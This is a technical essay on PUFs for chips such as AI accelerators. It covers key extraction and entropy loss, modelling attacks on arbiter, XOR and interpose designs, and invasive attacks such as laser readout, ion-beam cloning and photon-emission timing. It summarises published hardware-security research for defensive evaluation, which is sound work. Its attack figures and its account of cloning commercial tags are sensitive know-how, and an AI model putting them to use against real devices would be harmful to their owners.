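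Repetition makes the key more reliable, but it also makes the problem worse because more cells per block give the attacker more evidence about which candidate is right. *Entropy loss in PUF-based key generation schemes* (2014) calls this the repetition code pitfall. Kietzmann and colleagues estimated from the bias they had measured on 708 devices that a 24-byte code offset retained 182 bits of entropy with one repetition but only 82 with 13, so they advise using few repetitions.

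### Removing the bias first

A designer can remove the bias before applying the code. John von Neumann's classic method takes the cells in pairs, discards the pairs 00 and 11, and turns 01 into a 0 and 10 into a 1. If each cell starts at 1 with probability *p*, both surviving patterns have probability *p*(1 − *p*), so 0 and 1 are equally likely in the output whatever *p* is. The chip stores the positions of the surviving pairs as additional helper data. An attacker who reads this data learns that the two cells in each surviving pair differ, but not which of them is the 1.

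This requires more cells. At a bias of 62.7%, about 47% of the pairs survive, and each supplies one bit. The 1,785 fair bits for the design above would then take about 7,600 cells, or just under a kilobyte of SRAM. That would be a lot of memory for a tiny radio tag but trivial for a large processor. A variant keeps both cells of each surviving pair. Since they always have opposite values, they act as a two-fold repetition code without needing extra cells.

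Ueno, Kazumori and Homma (2020), in *Rejection Sampling Schemes for Extracting Uniform Distribution from Biased PUFs*, proposed a different way of discarding bits. Rejection sampling generally discards some of the more common values at random until the rest are balanced.

Von Neumann's method assumes that the two cells in each pair are independent and have the same bias. It doesn't remove patterns that recur on every chip. If the layout favours a 1 in the first cell of a pair and a 0 in the second, 10 is more common than 01, and the output is biased.

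### Codes that need fewer cells

Better codes need fewer cells and less helper data for a given error rate. In *A Robust SRAM-PUF Key Generation Scheme Based on Polar Codes*, Chen, Ignatenko and colleagues (2017) produced a 128-bit key from 1,024 cells and 896 bits of helper data. In simulations, the key failed at most once in a billion attempts at a 15% error rate.

A polar code mixes the response bits in a fixed pattern of XOR operations. The decoder works out the mixed bits one at a time, using the noisy reading and the bits it has already found. The mixing makes the bits at some positions almost certain and leaves others nearly random. At enrolment, the chip publishes the values at the 896 uncertain positions as helper data and uses the 128 reliable ones as the key. The decoder tracks the two most likely strings at once and uses a stored hash of the key to choose between them.

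Chen and colleagues compared this with earlier designs:

| Code | Cells | Helper bits | Failure rate | Errors in the cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCH with repetition | 2,226 | 2,052 | 10⁻⁹ | 13% |
| Reed–Muller | 2,048 | 2,048 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 14% |
| Reed–Solomon | 1,024 | 1,024 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 14% |
| Polar | 1,024 | 896 | 10⁻⁹ | 15% |

The comparison somewhat overstates the polar code's advantage. The BCH design has 2,226 − 2,052 = 174 bits left after publishing its helper data, which gives a 128-bit key some protection against bias, while the polar design has exactly 128 left. Chen and colleagues proved that the polar design's helper data reveals nothing about the key, but only for perfectly unbiased cells. With a bias of 51%, the general bound falls to about 99 bits. This is better than the 80 bits of the 1,785-cell design, but a real product would still need debiasing or more cells.

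They also conceded that decoding takes more work than with simpler codes and suggested leaving it to a server. Gao and colleagues also left decoding to a server, using a reverse fuzzy extractor. The chip computes fresh helper data from each new reading, which is easy. The server must hold the enrolled response, as it must with their enrolment at several temperatures. *Lightweight (Reverse) Fuzzy Extractor with Multiple Referenced PUF Responses* (2018) adds that publishing helper data for many slightly different readings can cause further entropy loss.

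A modern processor has room for its own decoder. Rübenacke, Cammerer and colleagues (2025), at the University of Stuttgart and NVIDIA, present one in *Serial Polar Automorphism Ensemble Decoders for Physical Unclonable Functions*. They aimed to recover a 312-bit secret with at most one failure per million attempts when 22% of the cells are in error. Their polar-code design needs 4,096 cells, in four segments of 1,024, compared with 7,161 for the best design they found using BCH and repetition codes.

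Rübenacke and colleagues' decoder makes 32 attempts at each segment and keeps the most likely result. For each attempt, it rearranges the bits so that every codeword becomes another valid codeword. One small circuit makes all the attempts in turn, which is slower than using 32 circuits but acceptable for a key that the chip rebuilds only occasionally. The decoder is a fifth of the size of one for a single 4,096-bit polar code. They estimated the area of the rearranging circuits with a 3-nanometre design library, which represents the kind of process used for current accelerators, but did not test a manufactured chip.

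The 312-bit secret also provides a margin against bias. If the chip needs only a 128-bit key, the general bound still guarantees that key up to a bias of about 51.6%, compared with 50.06% for the 1,785-cell design. However, the chip keeps the helper data in fuses, and the code offset takes 4,096 of them, while storing a 312-bit secret directly would take only 312.

### Using the reliability of each cell

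A majority vote gives an unstable cell as much weight as a stable one, while a soft-decision decoder accounts for each cell's error rate. Suppose a bit uses three cells. One, with an error rate of 0.1%, reads 1, and the other two, with error rates of 30%, read 0. A majority vote gives 0. The probability of these readings is 0.999 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 9%, if the true value is 1, but only 0.001 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.05%, if it is 0. The bit is therefore about 180 times more likely to be a 1.

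*Analysis of Communication Channels Related to Physical Unclonable Functions* (Maringer, Xhemrishi and colleagues, 2021) calculates how much an ideal code can gain from knowing each cell's error rate. If the decoder knows only the average error rate *p*, each cell can supply at most 1 − H(*p*) reliable bits, where H is the binary Shannon entropy. If it knows the rate for every cell, the limit is the average of 1 − H(*p*) over the cells. For example, if half the cells have no errors and half have a 20% error rate, a thousand cells can supply 531 bits when the decoder knows only the 10% average, and 639 when it knows each cell's rate. Practical decoders can gain more. Kietzmann and colleagues cite hardware designs that needed half as many cells as designs with ordinary decoding.

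The chip has to store the error rates, so they become part of the public helper data. Maringer and colleagues rely on an earlier theorem that publishing these rates does not, on average, reveal the expected value of a cell. But Delvaux and colleagues found that earlier work had underestimated the leakage from soft decisions, and that choosing only stable cells also leaks information.

Bias can explain how such a leak arises. In a balanced memory, a very stable cell is equally likely to be a 0 or a 1, but in a memory biased towards 1, the most stable cells are mostly 1s. Under the simple noise model used earlier, with normally distributed imbalances and 60% of cells starting at 1, about 73% of cells whose imbalance is two standard deviations in either direction start at 1. A public list of the most stable cells would therefore point to cells that are easier to guess than average. Selecting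 equal numbers of 0s and 1s could remedy this, but it requires someone to see the values at enrolment.

Pham and colleagues took cell selection furthest. Their 128 preselected cells needed only a Hamming code, a very simple code that corrects a single error. In tests at room temperature, at 40 to 80 °C and after five hours of continuous operation, no response had more than one wrong bit. The chip hashes the corrected response with SHA-256 and splits the 256-bit result into two keys. The procedure suits a sensor that runs on harvested energy.

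Five hours of testing is little evidence of reliability over years of use, and a code that corrects one error leaves almost no margin. If ageing raised the error rate of the selected cells to 0.1%, the key would fail about once in 130 attempts, and at 1%, more than a third of the time. The two keys are also weaker than their combined length suggests. A code that corrects one error in 128 bits reveals at least eight bits, so both keys together contain at most 120 bits of entropy. Hashing those bits into a longer string does not add entropy.

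### From a secret key to a certified key pair

The methods above give the chip a fixed secret, but a remote verifier should not have to know that secret. Dodis and colleagues note that the output of a fuzzy extractor can generate a private and a public key. The chip signs messages with the private key, and anyone with the public key can check the signatures.

A chip can easily derive an elliptic-curve signature key pair from its PUF key. It hashes the PUF key to obtain the private key *d*, a number within a known range, and then computes the public key *Q* = *dG*, where *G* is a fixed point on the curve. *Q* is quick to compute, but recovering *d* from it is impractical for ordinary computers. Since the PUF key is always the same, so are *d* and *Q*.

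RSA, an older signature system, needs two large prime numbers, and a random string is rarely prime. A fixed search procedure can start from the PUF key and find the same primes every time, but Delvaux and colleagues warn that this may take a lot of resources. The chip can instead generate an RSA key pair once, encrypt the private key with the PUF key and store the result in ordinary memory. That method also works with a private key made elsewhere, so a manufacturer could load the same identity into two chips. A buyer who wants each identity to come from the silicon should therefore ask how the private key was made.

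A manufacturer can certify the public key as follows:

1. In the factory, the chip reads its PUF, creates the helper data, derives the key pair and outputs the public key.
2. The manufacturer signs a certificate that links this public key to the chip's model and serial number.
3. Later, a verifier sends the chip a random number. The chip rebuilds its private key, signs the number and erases the private key from working memory.
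4. The verifier checks the signature with the public key in the certificate, and checks the certificate with the manufacturer's own public key.

The verifier needs no secret database of responses and cannot run out of challenges. The manufacturer doesn't have to know the private key if the chip creates its own helper data. Some designs save circuitry by having factory equipment create the helper data instead. The response then leaves the chip once, and anyone who records it at the factory can derive the private key. An attacker who later obtains the chip may also tamper with the helper data or exploit leakage during decoding.

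A certificate also makes a lost key hard to replace. If only the helper data is missing, the manufacturer can supply a copy, since the data is public. But if the response has drifted too far for the code to correct, a new enrolment produces a different key pair, and the old certificate no longer matches. Before certifying the new public key, the manufacturer would have to confirm that it came from the same chip. This is hard when the chip is in a distant data centre, because the owner could submit a key from another device.

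## Unpredictability: predicting a PUF's answers with a model

A chip with a certified key pair does not reveal its PUF response, whereas a strong PUF sends its responses to the verifier. This assumes that nobody can predict the next response from those already seen. In a modelling attack, an eavesdropper or the chip's owner looks for the rule that connects challenges to responses. For the arbiter PUF, this rule is a simple sum, and most later strong PUFs build on the arbiter design.

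### The additive delay model

Call the time by which the upper edge is ahead its lead, *D*. The lead is negative if the lower edge is ahead. A stage that sends the edges straight through changes the lead by a fixed amount *s*, which depends on how well its two straight paths match. A stage that swaps the edges first reverses the lead, because the edge that was ahead is now on the other path, and then changes it by another fixed amount, *x*:

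- Straight: new *D* = *D* + *s*
- Crossed: new *D* = −*D* + *x*

If *c* is +1 for a straight stage and −1 for a crossed one, a single formula covers both cases:

new *D* = *c*(*D* + (*s* − *x*)/2) + (*s* + *x*)/2

Every later crossing reverses the lead built up so far. After *n* stages, the result is

*D* = *w*₁φ₁ + *w*₂φ₂ + … + *w*ₙφₙ + *w*ₙ₊₁, where φᵢ = *c*ᵢ × *c*ᵢ₊₁ × … × *c*ₙ

Each φᵢ is a parity feature, equal to +1 if the edges cross an even number of times from stage *i* to the end and −1 if the number is odd. Anyone who knows the challenge can calculate these features. The weights *w* depend only on the chip's delays. The response is 1 if *D* is positive and 0 if it is negative.

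The two-stage circuit described earlier, for example, has weights of 2.5, −0.5 and 0. For the challenge 10, φ₁ is −1 and φ₂ is +1, so the lead is −2.5 − 0.5 = −3 picoseconds. This matches the arrival times of 203 and 200.

If the circuit gets a third stage that adds 2.5 picoseconds to the lead when straight and subtracts 2.5 when crossed, the weights become 2.5, −0.5, 2.5 and 0.

| Challenge | φ₁ | φ₂ | φ₃ | Lead | Response |
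|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 4.5 | 1 |
| 001 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −4.5 | 0 |
| 010 | −1 | −1 | +1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 011 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 100 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 101 | +1 | −1 | −1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 110 | +1 | −1 | +1 | 5.5 | 1 |
| 111 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −5.5 | 0 |

With the three features as coordinates, the eight challenges are the corners of a cube. The plane 2.5φ₁ − 0.5φ₂ + 2.5φ₃ = 0 separates the challenges with response 1 from those with response 0. An attacker who finds such a plane can predict all eight responses. The attacker doesn't need the actual delays in picoseconds, because doubling all the weights leaves every response the same.

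Suppose the attacker has seen only the responses to 000, 010 and 101, which are all 1. Adding up the features of these three challenges gives +1, −1 and +1, which are the features of 110. Since the constant weight is 0 here, the lead for 110 is the sum of three positive leads, so its response must also be 1. The other four challenges are at the opposite corners and must give 0, so the attacker can work out all eight responses from the three observed.

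In this example, the known responses determine the unseen one, but usually they only make one answer more likely. *Unified Framework for Qualifying Security Boundary of PUFs Against Machine Learning Attacks* (Fei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) works through a three-stage case in which three known responses let an attacker guess a fourth correctly about 70% of the time.

### Why a few thousand observations are enough

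A 64-stage arbiter has 2⁶⁴ challenges but only 65 weights. Each observed response rules out all the weights that would have put that challenge on the wrong side of the plane. Rührmair, Sehnke and colleagues (2010), in *Modeling Attacks on Physical Unclonable Functions*, found that the number of challenge-response pairs needed for a model with error rate ε is roughly

*N* ≈ 0.5(*n* + 1)/ε

For 64 stages and a 1% error rate, this gives 3,250 pairs. In their tests, 2,555 were enough, and the computation took 0.13 seconds on one core of an ordinary PC. Halving the error rate doubles the number of pairs needed, because a model that is right 99% of the time learns from only one new pair in a hundred.

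An impostor's model can make some errors and still pass. A real 64-stage arbiter PUF changes almost 5% of its responses when the temperature changes by 45 °C, so a verifier has to tolerate that many errors, and a model with 95% accuracy does as well as the chip. Training such a model took 640 challenge-response pairs and a hundredth of a second. If each authentication uses 128 response bits, an eavesdropper can collect that many pairs from five authentications.

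### XOR and feed-forward designs in 2010

Other researchers had modelled the plain arbiter PUF several years earlier. The main contribution of Rührmair's group was to defeat the designs meant to replace it.

In an XOR arbiter, the response depends on the sign of the product of all the chains' leads. Multiplying out this product gives another weighted sum, so a plane still separates the 1s from the 0s, but in a space with far more dimensions, about 83 million for six chains of 64 stages. Rührmair and colleagues avoided this space by fitting the chains' own 6 × 65 = 390 weights. However, the search can settle on weights that fit poorly and then has to start again. Restarts become more frequent as chains are added, though extra data reduces them.

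| Design with 64 stages | Pairs | Computing time on one core | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbiter | 2,555 | 0.13 seconds | 99% |
| XOR, 4 chains | 12,000 | 3.7 minutes | 99% |
| XOR, 5 chains | 80,000 | 2.1 hours | 99% |
| XOR, 6 chains | 200,000 | 31 hours | 99% |
| Feed-forward, 8 connections | 50,000 | 47 minutes per attempt | 99.5% in the best of 40 attempts |

The feed-forward model was more consistent than a real chip would be. Manufactured versions with seven connections reproduce only about 90% of their responses when conditions change.

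Ring oscillator PUFs could also be predicted when their comparisons were public. An attacker who saw 14,060 random comparisons among 256 oscillators could predict the rest with 99% accuracy.

All these results came from simulated PUFs. To imitate a noisy chip, Rührmair and colleagues flipped some of the responses used to fit the XOR models. They found that fitting the models to three to four times as many challenge-response pairs made up for the errors. The group later confirmed its findings with measurements from a real chip.

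They also explained why entropy is a poor guide to this kind of security. An XOR arbiter with eight chains of 256 stages contains about as many random delays as a single chain of 2,048 stages. By the formula above, about 100,000 pairs would be enough to model the single chain with a 1% error rate, but no attack of the time could model the XOR arbiter. They suggested eight chains of 512 stages as a manufacturable design that would resist the attacks of the time.

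### More chains, and what noise reveals

That advice lasted five years, until Becker (2015), in *The Gap Between Promise and Reality*, used the stability of responses to repeated challenges, which earlier attacks had ignored. Noise can change a chain's output only if the two edges arrive almost together. An unstable response therefore shows that the lead was close to zero, while a stable one suggests that it was large.

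This is especially damaging for XOR designs. If any one chain is close to a tie, the combined response becomes unstable. An attacker can therefore test a model of one chain against the pattern of unstable responses, and the other chains merely add noise to the comparison. Instead of fitting every chain at once, Becker modelled them one at a time. Simulations with 128 stages per chain gave these results, using 16 processor cores:

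| Chains | Responses the PUF itself gets right | Pairs | Computing time | Model accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 92.5% | 150,000 | 1.1 hours | 97.7% |
| 8 | 86.2% | 300,000 | 3.4 hours | 95.7% |
| 16 | 76.1% | 500,000 | 34 hours | 90.0% |
| 32, each with its own challenges | 63.7% | 2,000,000 | 60 hours | 83.6% |

The second column shows why designers cannot simply keep adding chains. If each chain is wrong with probability *e*, the combined response of *n* chains is right with probability

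(1 + (1 − 2*e*)ⁿ)/2

With *e* = 2%, this gives the reliabilities in the table to within a fraction of a percentage point. The test used earlier accepts up to 32 wrong bits out of 128, so a genuine chip with 16 chains would fail it about a third of the time. A genuine chip with 32 chains would almost always fail, but the attacker would still have an accurate model.

Less noisy chains give the attacker fewer unstable responses to learn from, but this improves security only modestly. An eight-chain design took 300,000 challenge-response pairs to model when its chains were right 98% of the time, and 2.5 million when they were right 99.8% of the time. A PUF that answers a million challenges a second would supply 2.5 million pairs in a few seconds, or somewhat longer with repeated readings.

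Becker also cloned a commercial radio tag sold for access control, payments and protection against counterfeits. The tag ran a single 64-stage arbiter four times and combined the results into each response bit. Four authentications took 172 milliseconds and supplied 1,024 bits, from which a laptop built a model in about 40 seconds. The model was right 85.8% of the time, close to the tags' own 87.5%. Becker did this for all ten tags tested. A programmable card costing less than $25 then passed as a genuine tag in the vendor's own test software. An attacker could read the card-shaped version of the tag through a wallet in someone's back pocket.

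### The interpose PUF and neural networks

The interpose PUF was designed to resist these attacks. Its upper layer inserts a bit into the lower layer's challenge. This bit is hidden from the attacker and affects about half of all responses. This stopped Becker's original attack, but researchers later found a version that works.

Wisiol and colleagues got around the hidden bit without using reliability. If an attacker guesses the bit at random, the data are still consistent for about 75% of the challenges, because the bit makes no difference for half of them and the guess is right for half of the rest. This was enough to train an accurate model of the lower layer, which they then used to infer the upper layer's output. The designers had estimated that eight chains in each layer would be as hard to model as an XOR arbiter with 12, but Wisiol and colleagues found the difficulty comparable to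 that of one with eight.

Their largest attacks, on simulated 64-bit designs, used 300 million challenge-response pairs for a PUF with eight chains in each layer and 750 million for one with a single upper chain and nine lower ones. The computations took between one and eight weeks on an eight-core machine, and the resulting models were over 95% accurate relative to the PUF's own reliability. At a million responses a second, an attacker could collect 750 million in twelve and a half minutes and would then no longer need the chip.

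Neural networks then cut the computing time. *A fast deep learning method for security vulnerability study of XOR PUFs* reports modelling an XOR PUF with nine 64-stage chains within ten minutes, whereas the fastest earlier method took more than a day and a half of parallel computing. Wisiol and colleagues compared several such networks in *Neural Network Modeling Attacks on Arbiter-PUF-Based Designs* (2022). They modelled XOR, feed-forward and interpose designs faster and at larger sizes than before, using about a tenth of the data, both in simulation and on real chips.

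That saving doesn't apply at every size. Fei and colleagues report that, to exceed 90% accuracy on 64-stage XOR arbiters, the 2022 networks needed 30,000 pairs for four chains, 2 million for six and 20 million for seven. Rührmair's group modelled six chains in 2010 with 200,000 pairs, though this took 31 hours. The amount of data still rises steeply with each chain if the attacker uses only the response values. An attack that Fei's group published in 2024 reduced the number of pairs for seven chains to 2.4 million.

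### Limiting the number of queries

A designer might accept that a model is possible and try to keep the attacker from collecting enough data to build one. This can work against an attacker who only eavesdrops. At 128 bits per authentication, collecting 200,000 pairs would take about 1,560 authentications, or more than four years of daily checks.

An owner can query the chip directly, so any limit on queries has to be built into the chip. One option is to make the PUF slow. Spreading 750 million responses over five years would allow one bit every 0.21 seconds, so a 128-bit answer would take 27 seconds, which might be acceptable for an occasional check. But the owner could still collect 300,000 responses in less than 18 hours, so the delay protects only designs for which no efficient attack exists. The owner also supplies the chip's power and clock and may be able to speed it up.

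A lifetime counter would be stricter, but it has to survive a loss of power, so the chip needs the secure permanent memory that a PUF was meant to avoid. An owner could also use up the allowance on purpose and leave a genuine chip unable to identify itself.

Forbidding repeated challenges would also deprive Becker's attack of its data, but *Breaking XOR Arbiter PUFs with Chosen Challenge Attack* (2023) reports that closely related challenges can reveal much the same information. This is because, in the additive model, two challenges that differ only in the first bit share every feature except φ₁, so if a chain's output changes between them, its lead was small.

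The chip could prevent this by contributing its own random number to each challenge. The verifier then cannot prepare a list of enrolled responses and needs a software model of the PUF to calculate the right one. As Becker points out, anyone with that model can imitate the chip. The commercial tags had this weakness even before the attack. Each tag carried an encrypted model of itself, so every reader that could decrypt the model could also clone the tag. A database of such models would be at least as sensitive as a database of secret keys.

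### Hiding responses behind a hash

A chip can also pass its responses through a one-way hash and send only the hash. Changing one response bit changes the hash completely, so an attacker can't fit a plane to the outputs. Rührmair and colleagues agree that this stops anyone who can only send challenges and read the hashes. An attacker who can tap the wires before the hash can still build a model.

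As with a key, the chip has to correct every error before hashing, so it needs helper data for each challenge. A hash alone is not a complete defence because, as Becker warns, this helper data can reveal which response bits are unstable, and the reliability attack needs that information.

The larger problem is that a chip with error correction, helper data and a hash has most of what it would need to derive a secret key from an SRAM PUF, so using a strong PUF no longer makes the chip much cheaper.

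### What a proof can establish

The security of each new design has remained uncertain until the next attack, so a mathematical proof would be valuable. In learning theory, a function is "probably approximately correct" learnable if an attacker can, with high probability, find a model whose error is as small as desired, using data and computing time that grow no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

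The plain arbiter is learnable in this sense, because the data needed grows in proportion to the number of stages divided by the permitted error. An XOR arbiter with a fixed number of chains is also learnable, because it too corresponds to a plane. But the number of dimensions of the space containing that plane grows roughly as the number of stages raised to the number of chains, so the guarantee soon becomes useless in practice. Wisiol and colleagues note that other researchers have published formal learning proofs for several PUF designs.

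Proving that a strong PUF cannot be learned is much harder. Wisiol and colleagues argue informally that proving no fast method can ever learn the PUF would seem to settle the P versus NP question. A computer can quickly check a guess of all the delays in a chip against the observed responses, and problems whose solutions are quick to check belong to the class NP. The proof would therefore seem to show that some problems in NP have no fast solution. A realistic proof has to start from an assumption, as proofs about most ciphers do.

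The lattice PUF follows this route, and its inventors describe it as provably secure against machine learning. The chip derives a secret from a weak PUF, corrects the errors, and uses the secret in a decryption function from lattice cryptography. The security of that function depends on the difficulty of solving large systems of equations that contain small errors, and predicting the PUF's responses would mean solving such a system. The argument is sound as long as the equations are as hard to solve as assumed and the secret stays in the chip. The unpredictability comes from the cryptography, since the PUF only supplies the key.

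### Memristive designs

Other designers have replaced delays with new materials. Garrard and colleagues use resistive memory, whose cells normally store data as high or low resistance. They leave the cells in their original state, in which resistance varies from cell to cell, and compare a cell on one chip with a cell on another. With 4,096 cells on each chip and eight levels of current, they have about 80 million comparisons left after removing unstable cells and pairs. Each challenge selects 256 of these, so there are (8 × 10⁷)²⁵⁶ possible challenges.

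As with the arbiter, that huge number is little evidence of unpredictability, because all the comparisons follow from at most 65,536 measurements, one for each cell at each current. The server predicts responses from a stored average for each measurement, so a compact model exists by design. An attacker who saw the raw comparisons could gradually rank the cells, as one can rank ring oscillators.

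The device protects itself against modelling by hashing the 256 bits with a fresh random number before it replies. Resistive memory makes the hash easier to use because its error rate is below 0.03%, so the device needs less error correction than most PUFs. Even at that rate, up to 7% of 256-bit responses would contain a wrong bit and produce the wrong hash, so the server would sometimes have to repeat the request.

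### The contest in 2025 and 2026

Designers continue to claim that their new PUFs resist modelling. Taghi Zadeh and Ahmadi list a 2025 PUF made from nanowires that kept prediction accuracy below 62% in its designers' tests, and a 2026 on-chip optical PUF with reportedly strong resistance. Even 62% accuracy could matter. If a model predicted each of 128 bits correctly with 62% probability, it would pass a test that allows 32 errors about once in 700 attempts, far more often than random guesses would.

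A design that has withstood its inventors' attacks may still fail against someone else's. Fei and colleagues point out that the interpose PUF appeared in 2018 and was broken in 2020, and that a mixed feed-forward XOR design from 2020 was broken in 2024. Good results for uniqueness and randomness had not predicted either failure.

A framework from January 2026 is meant to measure predictability without waiting for an attack. It simulates at least a million PUFs of one design and groups those that give the same responses to a set of known challenges. An attacker who knows only those responses can't tell the PUFs in a group apart. The framework then tests each group on new challenges. If most PUFs in a group give the same response to a new challenge, the attacker can predict it.

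Knowing even one response helped predict others. It shifted the expected response of a 64-stage arbiter by 0.1 to 0.2 for many new challenges, on a scale from −1 (always 0) to +1 (always 1), which would make a guess right 55% to 60% of the time. For a feed-forward design, the shift was only 0.02 to 0.04. Fei and colleagues also found a shift in the configurable tristate PUF, which switches between several kinds of circuit and had not been publicly broken. They conclude that it is insecure and that a suitable attack will eventually appear.

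That conclusion goes further than the evidence, because a small advantage after one observation does not show how much data or computing time a useful model would take. The framework's measure shows little added security beyond five XOR chains, yet attacks that use only response values need several times more data for each extra chain.

The method also works less well with larger numbers of observations. Twenty yes-or-no responses have about a million possible patterns, so with more than twenty, most of a million simulated PUFs are alone in their group, and the framework discards them. It keeps groups of two, but two PUFs that respond at random agree half the time, which the formula counts as an average bias of 0.5 even though the attacker has learned nothing. The framework is therefore useful for comparing designs after a few observations, but the attacks described here used between several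 hundred and several hundred million.

*Cross-Layer Roots of Trust* (August 2026) recommends directly testing a PUF's resistance to modelling instead of inferring it from the number of challenges. No arbiter-based design has yet combined low cost, reliable responses and a long record of withstanding such tests.

### Why these attacks do not reach an SRAM key

A modelling attack needs responses to learn from and some structure that connects them. An attacker targeting a key derived from an SRAM PUF has neither, because the response stays inside the chip and each cell has its own mismatch. Even someone who knew the values of half the cells would learn little about the others beyond the biases described earlier. A verifier sees only a public key and signatures. Predicting the next signature would require breaking the signature scheme, which cryptographers have studied far more closely than any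 one PUF.

The practical option for an AI accelerator is a weak PUF that supplies a secret key, with ordinary cryptography to prove that the chip holds the key. The accelerator's owner could query a strong PUF for years and use the answers to model it. A strong PUF would avoid the need for a cryptographic circuit, but a large processor has ample room for one.

Rührmair and colleagues caution that immunity to modelling does not make an SRAM PUF safer overall, because an attacker may read the cells physically, observe side channels or use malicious software. An SRAM PUF is more exposed than a hidden strong PUF to an attacker who can tap the chip's internal wires, because the attacker needs to read the SRAM response only once but would have to record a great many responses to model the strong PUF.

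## Unclonability: what an attacker holding the chip can read or copy

An SRAM PUF resists modelling because its response stays inside the chip. The usual argument that it also resists an attacker who has the chip in a laboratory is that the chip contains no secret while the power is off, only transistors that differ slightly, and that opening the chip to examine them disturbs those differences and changes the response. If so, the attacker can neither read the secret nor make a second chip that produces it.

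Several research groups, many in Berlin and Munich, have tested this reasoning, often with equipment made for failure analysis (finding out why a chip is faulty).

### With the power off

A stored key remains in permanent memory when a chip loses power, so an attacker can take the unpowered chip apart and look for it. An SRAM, ring-oscillator or arbiter PUF has no response until power returns, so the attacker must keep the chip working throughout the attack, which rules out the most destructive methods. Tebelmann et al., in *Side-Channel Analysis of the TERO PUF*, list the absence of key material in an unpowered chip as an advantage of PUFs.

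The mismatch that produces the response is still in the chip. In *Physical Vulnerabilities of Physically Unclonable Functions*, Helfmeier, Boit and colleagues divide a PUF system into the physical characteristic, the circuit that turns it into bits and the logic that uses those bits, any of which an attacker may target. In principle, an attacker could measure every transistor of an unpowered SRAM, but it is far easier to switch the chip on and read the bits the mismatch produces.

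An oxide-rupture PUF is an exception, because an attacker who could tell broken layers from intact ones in a dead chip would know the response. PUFsecurity evidently takes this possibility seriously, since its article on the trade site Design & Reuse lists countermeasures against voltage contrast, a way of seeing electrical differences under an electron microscope.

SRAM also loses its data gradually after power is cut. Oren, Sadeghi and Wachsmann (2013), in *On the Effectiveness of the Remanence Decay Side-Channel to Clone Memory-based PUFs*, exploited this decay to recover the secret responses of SRAM PUFs on 65-nanometre chips without opening them. The attack depends on the device reusing the PUF's cells as ordinary memory, which designers do to save silicon. Reserving a block that other software cannot write to would remove this weakness, and it also helps with ageing.

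### Whether opening the chip disturbs the PUF

A chip's transistors are in a thin layer at its front, beneath many layers of wiring, so failure analysts often work from the back, where infrared light passes through the silicon. Helfmeier and colleagues report that removing up to 99% of a chip's thickness did not change the response of its SRAM PUF. They describe tamper evidence, which means that an intrusion leaves a detectable change, as "generally assumed and seldom verified".

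The resilience has the same origin as the PUF's reproducibility, because a response that survives heat, voltage changes and age will probably survive careful thinning too. Error correction makes the PUF even less sensitive to intrusion. The 1,785-cell design described earlier recovers its key almost every time with 15% of its cells in error, so on a chip with 5% noise, an intrusion that flipped 5% of the cells would go unnoticed.

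Delay PUFs may be more delicate. Tajik, Dietz and colleagues acknowledge in *Physical Characterization of Arbiter PUFs* that thinning the chip can destroy the PUF. But they needed a thinned chip only to learn the circuit's layout, and they expected to measure other chips of the same design without thinning them.

### Reading and copying an SRAM response

After power-up, an SRAM PUF's entire response stays in its cells until something overwrites it. A laser microscope can read the cells from the back of the chip, because the laser's effect on the chip's current depends on whether a cell holds a 0 or a 1. In *Invasive PUF Analysis*, Nedospasov, Helfmeier and colleagues (2013) read SRAM PUFs this way on two microcontrollers with features of about 600 and 300 nanometres. One scan covered hundreds of bytes, more than most keys need. Helfmeier and colleagues show the same result for a 180-nanometre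 microcontroller. The cells' contents had to stay constant during the scan.

Helfmeier, Boit and colleagues (2013) also made a physical clone. They used a focused ion beam, an instrument for cutting and repairing tiny circuits, to alter a chip so that its SRAM PUF gave the same response as the original. They believed it was the first physical clone of a PUF.

The clone is compatible with the argument that nobody can place dopant atoms one by one. Its atoms were in different places from the original's, but its bits matched, and a verifier checks only the bits. The argument therefore shows that a factory cannot produce a duplicate by repeating the manufacturing process, but it does not rule out editing a chip afterwards.

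Cloning a full key would take much more work than a proof of concept. On an unmodified second chip, about 890 of the 1,785 cells in the earlier design would start at the wrong value. An attacker would rarely have a reason to correct them, because anyone who has read the response and the public helper data can calculate the key in software and answer a remote verifier from any computer.

### Measuring an arbiter's delays from its light

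A transistor occasionally gives off a photon when it switches. Tajik and colleagues used this light to time the edges in an eight-stage arbiter PUF they had built on a 180-nanometre programmable logic chip. By averaging many measurements, they reached a resolution of 6 picoseconds with equipment that cost about 30,000 euros. They then predicted the timing of challenges they had not yet measured. For one of these, they predicted a difference of 195 picoseconds between the two paths and measured 199.

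This attack gets around several defences against modelling. It does not use the PUF's responses, so hashing them makes no difference. An XOR arbiter gives little extra protection because each chain emits light before the circuit combines their outputs. Tajik and colleagues calculate that a 64-stage arbiter would take 65 challenges, compared with the 2,555 challenge-response pairs that Rührmair's group needed. They calculate that nine such chains would take 585 (9 × 65).

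They also calculated what an attacker would need to recover every delay in an ordinary arbiter PUF, whose paths cross. A chain of *n* stages has 4*n* delays. Timing edges over the whole chain gives only 2*n* + 2 independent equations, so the attacker would need another 2*n* − 2 measurements of parts of the chain. Predicting responses requires less information, because they depend only on the *n* + 1 weights of the additive delay model.

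The attack takes more measuring than the small number of challenges suggests, because photons are so rare that Tajik and colleagues repeated each challenge 50 million times. At four million repetitions a second, this took 12.5 seconds. Timing both paths for 65 challenges would take about 27 minutes. But if the PUF gave only one bit every 0.21 seconds, the rate considered earlier as a defence against modelling, a single measurement would take four months. A speed limit that the owner could not bypass would therefore be much more effective against this attack than against modelling.

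The test circuit was also an easy target because it had two separate chains instead of crossing paths, it had no latch at the end, and its programmable wiring made some delay differences very large. A resolution of 6 picoseconds might not be enough for a custom arbiter with delay differences of a few picoseconds.

### Once rebuilt, a PUF key is an ordinary key

To use a PUF key, the chip must rebuild it and place it in registers, the small memory cells that feed a cipher or signature circuit. The key is then an ordinary string of bits, and an attacker can look for it in the same places as a key loaded from a fuse. Helfmeier and colleagues add that an attacker may ignore the key and read the decrypted data as the processor handles it. In their view, a PUF adds only a layer of obfuscation against a fully invasive attacker.

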